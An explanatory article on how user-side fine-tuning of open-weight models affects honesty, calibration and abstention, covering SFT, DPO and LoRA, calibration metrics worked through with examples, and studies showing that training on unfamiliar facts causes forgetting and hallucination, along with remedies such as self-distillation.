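# Does user-side fine-tuning of open models erode honesty and calibration?

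## What do honesty and calibration mean for a fine-tuned model, and how are they measured?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it learns a task, a subject or a way of writing. Anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune an open-weight model, which is one whose maker has put its parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights) online for others to download, run and retrain. They can soon tell whether the model does the new task, but it is harder to tell whether it still gives true answers, declines to answer when it does not know, and shows confidence that matches how often it is right.

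Honesty and calibration are different properties, and a fine-tune can damage one without damaging the other. Two papers with seemingly contradictory results can therefore both be right. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, severely undermines a model's honesty. Shi and colleagues measured honesty by counting how often a model declined questions that have no answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports that the same kind of training can make a model's confidence much more reliable. Xie and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy.

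### Who fine-tunes open models

Much of this activity passes through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models at the start of December 2026, and a large share of them are altered versions of other people's models. Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 170,000 derivatives. That figure comes from Hugging Face's autumn survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. The summer survey, which Constellation Research quotes, listed 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 added each day.

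Such counts are less reliable than they look. Alibaba's own figure, given to Fortune (2026) in August, was above 300,000. None of these figures counts only fine-tunes, because many derivatives are quantised copies, which are the same model stored with fewer bits per weight so that it fits on a smaller machine.

Individuals and small groups do much of this work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage large developers' models. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) put independent developers' share of downloads at 39% in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. About half of all models on the platform have fewer than 200 downloads, so the maker of a typical fine-tune may be the only person who ever tests it. Fine-tunes are also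 built on other fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models, found large family trees of this kind, and a user who downloads a model far down one of them inherits the changes earlier developers made. For that user, the base model is the model as downloaded, even if its original maker or later developers had already trained it to chat.

Users mostly fine-tune models for modest purposes. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) describes a typical small job, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to use a particular tone of voice, with training sets of 100 to 9,000 examples. With five passes through the data and 32 examples per update, training on the smallest set changes the weights only about sixteen times. Other users train a model to answer medical questions or to judge whether a chatbot's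 replies are safe.

### What training does to the probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the maker shows it an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of whichever token actually followed. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

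Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39; at 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

Training with this loss pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. If a context occurs a hundred times and the same token follows it seventy times, the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 0.7. Xie and colleagues argue that, for this reason, pre-training naturally promotes calibration, provided the training data represents the questions the model will later face. A few hundred examples written by one person may not represent those questions.

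Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. The user supplies questions with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers, token by token. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true or whether the model had any means of knowing it. When the example answers are confident and wrong, the loss falls as the model learns to answer the same way.

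Preference tuning works from comparisons. The user supplies two answers to the same question and marks one as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss is

Loss = −log σ( β · log [ r(preferred) / r(rejected) ] )

averaged over all pairs. The term r(answer) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before the training started. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the user sets. Only the ratio counts. If the preferred answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the ratio is 4. If the preferred answer becomes *half* as probable and the rejected one falls to an eighth, the ratio is also 4, and the loss is the same. So DPO has no term that ties a probability to a frequency, and the pull towards calibration that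 SFT has in principle is missing. ORPO, another common method, adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss and does without the frozen copy.

### LoRA

The obstacle to full fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change, is memory. The usual training software keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and one of the squared gradient. According to *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023), this takes three times as much memory as the weights alone. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each therefore needs 14 gigabytes to load and about 42 to train, before counting the text being processed, while a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24.

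Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets round this. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, then B is 4096 × r and A is r × 4096. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W, but the user trains and stores only B and A. W has 4096 × 4096 = 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, which is under 0.8% as many. Yang and colleagues, using rank 8, trained roughly six million weights across a whole seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

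The constant α scales the correction. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which fine-tunes models to judge safety, sets α equal to r, so the factor is 1. With α at 32 and r at 16, the same B and A would produce a correction twice as large. B normally starts at zero, so W′ initially equals W and the model behaves exactly as it did when downloaded. The correction is less flexible than full fine-tuning because it can alter a layer's output in at most r independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could alter it in 4096.

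The trained correction is called an adapter, and it is shared as a small separate file. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face, and *ALTO* (2026) calls LoRA the de facto method for adapting language models to custom tasks. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, needs only two commands beyond an ordinary training script, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Unsloth and bitsandbytes further reduce the memory and time needed, and people without a suitable GPU can rent LoRA training through Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab. None of these steps requires the user to measure anything except the training loss.

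### Five properties that are easy to confuse

The table shows possible answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, though many people guess Sydney. For each property, the table gives an answer that satisfies that property but fails another.

| Property | What one compares | An answer that passes | What the same answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The statement and the facts | "Canberra, according to the atlas you attached", when the user attached no atlas | Faithful reporting |
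| Honesty | The statement and what the model knows | "Sydney", from a model whose training text consistently had it wrong | Truthfulness |
| Calibration | Confidence and accuracy, over many answers | "Sydney, 60% sure", from a model that is right in 60% of such cases | Truthfulness |
| Abstention | The choice to answer and whether the model knows | "I don't know", from a model that has no idea but puts its confidence in knowing at 95% when asked to rate it | Calibration |
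| Faithful reporting | An account and the reasoning, source or action it describes | "The article gives Sydney as the capital", when the article does | Truthfulness, if the reader takes it as the answer |

Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, so researchers use stand-ins for what it knows. They may count a model as knowing a fact if it reliably gives the right answer over repeated attempts, or they may train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to see whether that activity differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues split honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognising the limits of what one knows, and self-expression, which is stating those limits faithfully. Failures of either kind look identical from the outside, because both produce a fluent false answer, which most people would call a hallucination.

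Calibration, unlike the other four, is a property of a set of answers rather than a single one. To judge whether "Sydney, 60% sure" reflects good calibration, one has to gather the model's other answers given with 60% confidence and count how many were right. Calibration neither requires knowledge nor follows from it. For example, a model that knows very little can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is low to match.

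Abstention is the easiest of these to measure badly. Shi and colleagues use two measures. One is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of declined questions that were unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined). The other is the gap between the share of unanswerable questions the model declines and the share of answerable ones it declines. The gap matters because a model can get a fairly high F1 score by declining everything. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, such a model has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 67% but a gap of zero. One of the repair methods Shi and colleagues compare, which they call rehearsal, produced almost this result on a set of questions with false premises, with an F1 score of 67.05% and a gap of 2.28 percentage points. Judged by the F1 score alone, rehearsal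 would have seemed to restore the model's honesty.

### Why lost refusals say little about honesty

The better-known side effect of fine-tuning is that a model stops refusing harmful requests. Some users want this. An "uncensored" derivative of Qwen3.8-27B with 1.73 million downloads was trending on Hugging Face in early December 2026. Studies such as *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), which examines safety and fairness after adapter training, address this kind of damage.

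Tests made of harmful requests don't measure honesty, because they don score whether answers are true and include no questions that the model is unable to answer. A model makes a safety refusal because of what the user wants to do, whereas it abstains because of what it doesn't know. If a model explains correctly and with appropriate confidence how to pick a lock, it has lost a refusal but kept its truthfulness and calibration. Another model may refuse every request about locks and still invent the winner of a village chess tournament in 1897, and a test of harmful requests would miss the invention.

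Refusal and abstention may be somewhat connected because, as Shi and colleagues note, makers usually instil both at the same stage of training, and models express them in similar words ("I'm sorry, but I can't…"). Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every question gets a full answer might well weaken both. But that is a guess about one mechanism, and confirming it for a given model requires measuring abstention separately. Shi and colleagues call their gap measure "Refusal Δ", although it tracks abstention, and software that counts phrases like "I can't" will also mix the two up.

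### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Checking calibration requires a number for how confident the model is. The three common ways to get one can give different results.

One measure of a model's confidence is **the probability of the answer tokens**. The model has already computed a probability for each token it produced, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This works well when the answer must come from a short list. Xie and colleagues correct the result by dividing it by the total probability of the permitted answers. For example, on a true-or-false question, a model might give "True" 0.42 and "False" 0.14, with the remaining 0.44 spread over other openings such as "The" or "Well". The raw confidence in "True" is 0.42, but the corrected confidence is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.14) = 0.75. In their tests, the corrected figure separated right answers from wrong ones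 consistently better than the raw one.

Multiplying token probabilities is an unreliable way to measure a model's confidence in a free-text answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35, so a long answer can score low just because it is long. The probability of a single claim is also split among different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

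**The probability of "Yes".** The model first writes its answer. The tester then asks whether that answer is correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No", and reads the probabilities of those two tokens:

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

This turns an open question into a two-way choice, so the length and wording of the answer no longer distort the calculation. It requires one extra token of output and access to the model's probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022, asking for the probability that an answer was true. Xie and colleagues' version divides by the combined probability of the two permitted replies, as in the true-or-false case.

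To measure **verbalised confidence**, the tester asks the model to state how sure it is as a percentage. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, and the stated percentage is what an ordinary user would see. But the model produces that percentage the same way it produces any other text. If a user fine-tunes on examples that never express doubt, the percentage may rise without any change in how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can also learn to add "I'm about 70% sure" to its answers because the examples did.

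A calibration figure means little unless the measurement method is known. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4, a Chinese open-weight model with nine billion parameters, as downloaded. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, they used the answer probabilities and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.016, which is excellent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, they used the "Yes" method and found a gap of 0.315. Both the questions and the method changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the difference. The same tests also show that a model can be poorly calibrated before fine-tuning. The average gap was 0.163 for the Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and 0.256 for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size. A poor score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning worsened calibration unless the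 model scored better beforehand on the same questions with the same method.

### Three scores, and what each one misses

Suppose a user asks a model ten questions and records its confidence in each answer. Before fine-tuning, the model gives five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.4, and two are right. After fine-tuning, the model gives the same ten answers, but its confidence is 0.95 for each of the first five and 0.85 for each of the other five.

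**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Before tuning, confidence matches accuracy in both bins (0.8 against four in five, 0.4 against two in five), so ECE is 0. After tuning, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.45. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30. ECE does not show the direction of the error, but comparing mean confidence with accuracy does. Mean confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.90 while accuracy stayed at 0.60, so the model has become overconfident.

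**The Brier score** doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Before tuning, the four right answers at 0.8 contribute 0.04 each and the wrong one 0.64; the two right answers at 0.4 contribute 0.36 each and the three wrong ones 0.16 each. The total is 2.00 over ten answers, for a score of 0.200. After tuning, the total is 3.125 and the score is 0.3125. The increase of 0.1125 is due entirely to miscalibration, since it equals the average of the squared gaps in the two bins, 0.15² and 0.45².

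**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In 12 pairs, the right answer is in the confident group and the wrong one is in the doubtful group, so each pair counts as 1. In 10 pairs, both answers are in the same group, so each pair counts as half. In the last two, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so they count as 0. The total is 17 out of 24, or 0.708. After tuning, the confident group's 0.95 is still above the doubtful group's 0.85, so every comparison comes out the same way and AUROC stays at 0.708.

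| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the first five answers (four right) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Confidence of the other five answers (two right) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.3125 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.708 |

The fine-tuned model still ranks its answers as well as the original did, so someone who knew about the shift could recover the original confidence scores by relabeling 0.95 as 0.8 and 0.85 as 0.4. A user who did not know about it, and who accepts any answer above 0.7, would accept more wrong answers. That user would have accepted five answers from the original model, one of them wrong, but would accept all ten from the fine-tuned model, four of them wrong.

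Relying on ECE alone can mislead in the other direction. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of 0, because six of the ten are right. But its AUROC would be only 0.5, because identical confidence scores can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.24 would partly reflect this weakness.

ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Xie and colleagues sort the answers for each task into ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which is sensible for a large test. With only ten answers, each bin would hold one, and its accuracy could only be 0 or 1. The perfectly calibrated model in the example would then have an ECE of 0.40, and the overconfident model would coincidentally have the same score. A hobbyist who tests a fine-tune on a few dozen questions may therefore get a large ECE because of the binning rather than the model's calibration.

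## Does teaching a model new facts make it hallucinate?

Teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate, usually once training has gone on long enough for the model to learn them. A model learns unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learns them, it starts to give wrong answers to some questions it used to get right. Training on facts the model already knows does far less harm.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

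Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave this question its standard experimental form. They wanted to vary the amount of new knowledge in a training set, so they first had to find out what the model knew. Their model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and their questions came from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model ten times, each time after four different worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's most likely answer and drew sixteen more with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers placed the question in one of four categories:

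| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right every time | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right some of the time | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a random draw sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
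| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

About 36% of the questions were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets. Accuracy fell as the unknown share rose, most of all in long runs. The model learned unknown examples more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set barely changed accuracy. After fifty passes it had learned them all, and including them clearly reduced accuracy.

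A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Hallucination rises linearly with the number of unknown facts the model has learned, which may be far fewer than the number in the training file. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns every one, the formula gives an accuracy loss of 0.5 × 8.3 = 4.15 percentage points. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after fifty passes.

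Those averages include many questions the model could never answer, so they understate how much accuracy it loses on the facts it knew best. When every training fact was unknown to the model, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

Training on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% against 40.5% for highly known facts, because the model got better at retrieving facts of that kind. A training set of only highly known facts is therefore not necessarily the safest. But training on "maybe known" facts can also make a model less reliable on facts it knew well. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B on "maybe known" facts alone, using LoRA at rank 64, and then sorted all the facts again. Of the 34,426 facts that had been highly known, 21% fell to a lower category. For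 Llama 3 8B, 14% did. Some of this is noise, since a fact near a boundary can change category from one test to the next.

### What happens to the facts a model already had

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined the damage more closely in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They therefore measure a kind of forgetting, and their results provide little evidence about whether a model invents answers to questions it could never answer.

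They used only the two extremes of the four categories, training on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They tested on a separate set of highly known facts that they had kept out of training. The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and they fine-tuned all of them.

In the first pass or two, the model learned to answer in the short form used in the examples, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off only when it had finished learning them. A second run, on known facts alone, showed no decline and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning as such did not cause the drop. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern and ended 11 to 12 points below their runs on known facts alone.

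Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" questions in the smaller model. The pattern reversed for "weakly known" facts, where training on known facts alone cut accuracy from around 16% to 4 or 5%, while the mixed training set left it at about 14%. Training a model to recall only famous facts may make obscure ones harder to recall, which would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that highly known facts are not the best training set.

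### Habit, capacity or interference

Researchers have offered three explanations for the damage. One is a learned *habit* of answering. Every training example contains a confident answer, so the model learns to give one even when it has no basis for it. Another is limited *capacity*. The weights can hold only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. According to the third, *interference*, a model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing what it stores about one name disrupts what it stores about the others.

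To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both. A habit of answering should form equally with either kind of name, since the model has no grounds for any of the answers. If capacity were the problem, the effect should depend on the number of new facts, not on the places' names. Interference should cause harm only when the new names resemble real ones.

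The model learned every new fact in both conditions, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. With a million name-like places, accuracy on the held-out real facts fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale. Since a model of modest size could learn a million new facts with little harm to the old ones, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the larger drop. Changing the answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented names or random codes, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers.

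They also built intermediate names by swapping one or two pieces of each invented name for pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

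| New place names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises at every step. This is better evidence for interference than the original contrast, because identifiers differ from place names in many ways and a model might treat them as a different kind of thing.

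### Why learning about Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, an old idea in the theory of neural networks. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key *k*, which is the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer, such as Italy, has a vector *u*. The memory is a matrix W that adds together one product for every stored fact:

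W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

To find Milan's country, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with the vector for each country. The score of country y is

score of y for Milan = u(y)ᵀ W k(Milan)

and the country with the highest score becomes the answer. Now suppose the user trains the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". One training step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u(Greece) − ū) k(Bergadena)ᵀ

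where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to each answer. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, as intended. But Milan's country comes out of the same matrix, so its scores move as well:

change in the score of y for Milan = η × ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals cosine similarity for keys of length 1. The part before the last factor is the push towards Greece. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, sets how much of that push reaches Milan.

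As an invented example, suppose Italy's score for Milan is 2 points higher than Greece's, and learning the new fact raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 4. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 2.8, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, the score rises by only 0.4, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel, leaving a random disturbance. Its size depends on S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan's key. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

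P(forget Milan) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where m is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, d is the length of the vectors, and g is a function that falls as its input grows. A large lead protects a fact, which would explain why "maybe known" facts fared worse than highly known ones. A high learning rate puts it at risk.

The account predicts the order of the results correctly but not their size. With the similarities in the table, S would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²) and about 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places (10,000 × 0.71²). The identifiers should therefore do far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. Raw cosine similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, since vectors inside a language model tend to share a common direction whatever they represent. Kaplan and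 colleagues present the account only as a way to predict rankings.

They did find traces of interference inside the model. In every run, the vectors for held-out places shifted by about 5% during the first pass, as the model learned the answer format. The shift stopped there with identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like places.

### Which part of the model changes

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to the position where the answer will appear. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research suggests that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in these feed-forward networks.

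When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward networks, held-out accuracy ended at 78.2%, compared with 78.0% when they trained the whole model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, had already suggested that forgetting occurs mainly in the feed-forward networks. They trained a small model with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Performance on the original people collapsed, while the model's attention patterns barely changed. A toy network with no attention behaved in much the same way.

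The collapse came within the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Stopping early would therefore not have prevented it, although it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Mixing some of the original biographies back into the data made the final drop smaller but not the initial one. Further training on people already in the model's training data caused no collapse, and in one such run accuracy on people who had rarely appeared in that data rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

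Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that new facts do harm that familiar ones don't. They invented a set of people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and made some of them "known" to Qwen 2.5 1.5B through an extra round of pre-training. They then fine-tuned the model for three passes, a realistic schedule for a hobbyist. When all the facts in the fine-tuning data were known, the model correctly answered 54.9% of birth-year questions about held-out people. When the birth years in the data belonged to unknown people, accuracy fell to 25.2% on those questions and by at most 3.2 points on the other three attributes. Part of the drop may have come from less practice with known birth years, since the unknown ones replaced them. Keeping a few known birth years in the data made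 the drop considerably smaller.

They also found that similar wording spread the damage more than similar meaning did. After the model trained on reasoning questions about unknown people, the researchers tested it on reworded versions. Accuracy dropped by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words but meant something different, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words. Like the Bergadena experiment, this suggests that training on a new fact does the most harm on questions that look similar to it.

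Dang and colleagues disagree with Zucchet and colleagues about attention. In their runs, the model paid less attention to the person's name after learning new facts, and the larger the decline, the more answers it got wrong. When they penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, the model forgot less. This evidence is not conclusive, and the weaker attention may be a symptom of changes elsewhere. On one test, made of real Wikidata questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even as attention to names fell further. In Kaplan and colleagues' feed-forward run, the model forgot just as much with its attention weights frozen.

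### The case for a learned habit

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate as a habit. The people who write the example answers don't know what the model knows. If the model is trained to copy answers it could not have produced itself, it learns to give similar answers without any basis for them.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made this testable in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on a "blind guess" whenever a new question was unfamiliar. When a model cannot answer a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually get. The blind guess is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples.

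One study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four options, and the second model's towards half B and half C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the two sets, so the model must have learned how to guess from them.

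Reinforcement learning, which trains on scores instead of example answers, produced the same behaviour. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for declining to answer, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. Guessing was the sensible choice, since a random pick from four options loses only 1.75 points on average. The model declined to answer those questions when there was no penalty for declining.

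Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found something similar in ordinary chat data. They split the answers in a public collection of crowd-written conversations into single claims and checked whether a pre-trained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could recall each one. It could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on factual knowledge, so even a general-purpose dataset teaches a small model to assert things it doesn't know. They then made three versions of the training set, changing only the share of known claims. All three had the same prompts and the same 302 examples of declining to answer. They asked the model trained on each version for biographies of 500 people.

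| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia, where the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Forgetting might explain some of the difference in accuracy, but it does not readily explain the first column of results. All three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining, but only the one that was not also trained to make unfounded claims declined often. Because it declined more, it also produced fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the model trained on an even mixture.

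These results are compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' rejection of the habit explanation, because the studies tested different kinds of questions. Milan is familiar, and models in Kang and colleagues' experiments kept answering familiar questions well. A habit of guessing would do harm on questions the model could never answer, which Kaplan and colleagues excluded by definition. Interference better explains lost knowledge and habit better explains bluffing, and a user who trains a model on new facts can get both problems.

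In an older study, Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unknown places could make a model worse at answering who founded a company. The effect was smaller than on the question types used in training (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3), and they took it as a sign of a general habit of ungrounded answering. But the names and wording in the two sets of questions may overlap, so interference could also have caused the drop.

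### Ways to limit the damage

If a user wants only a new format or style, the model doesn't need to learn the facts in the examples. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained only the attention layers and froze everything else. The model still learned the question-and-answer format, and held-out accuracy ended at 93.1%, against 78.0% for standard training, but it learned just 1% of the new facts. They also tried training other parts of the model alone, and found that the less a part could learn, the less the model forgot. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so they had to train only one of the four matrices in each attention block to prevent it.

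For users who do want the new facts, they propose self-distillation. The model first trains for one pass on known facts, to learn the format. A frozen copy of it at that point becomes the "teacher". Training then continues on the full data with an extra penalty:

Loss = L(task) + λ τ² × average over tokens of KL( softmax(z(teacher)/τ) ‖ softmax(z(model)/τ) )

L(task) is the ordinary SFT loss. The z terms are the raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The constant λ, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty, and τ, here 0.5, sharpens the probabilities before the comparison. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the teacher gives two candidate answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model in training gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.01. If the model gives them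 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty discourages wider changes to its answers.

With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
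| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

LoRA helped a little, but far less than self-distillation. Its adapters covered every part of the model and could change it enough to learn the new facts and forget old ones. Three other methods that penalise the weights directly ended between 80.4% and 82.6%. On the associative-memory account, this may be because limiting the size of a weight change doesn't control which stored facts it affects. Self-distillation limits changes in the model's answers. It worked almost as well when the penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but failed with 76 random tokens, so it seems important to preserve the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

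Self-distillation requires a second copy of the model in memory during training, which is a lot for a consumer graphics card. In principle, LoRA could eliminate most of this extra memory use, since the teacher and the model being trained could share the frozen weights and differ only in their adapters.

An easier remedy is to change the order of the data. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and saved a batch of known ones for the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on questions about known people came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. The same examples in shuffled order helped less. These tests covered old knowledge, so they don't show how many of the new facts the model retains after the final batch.

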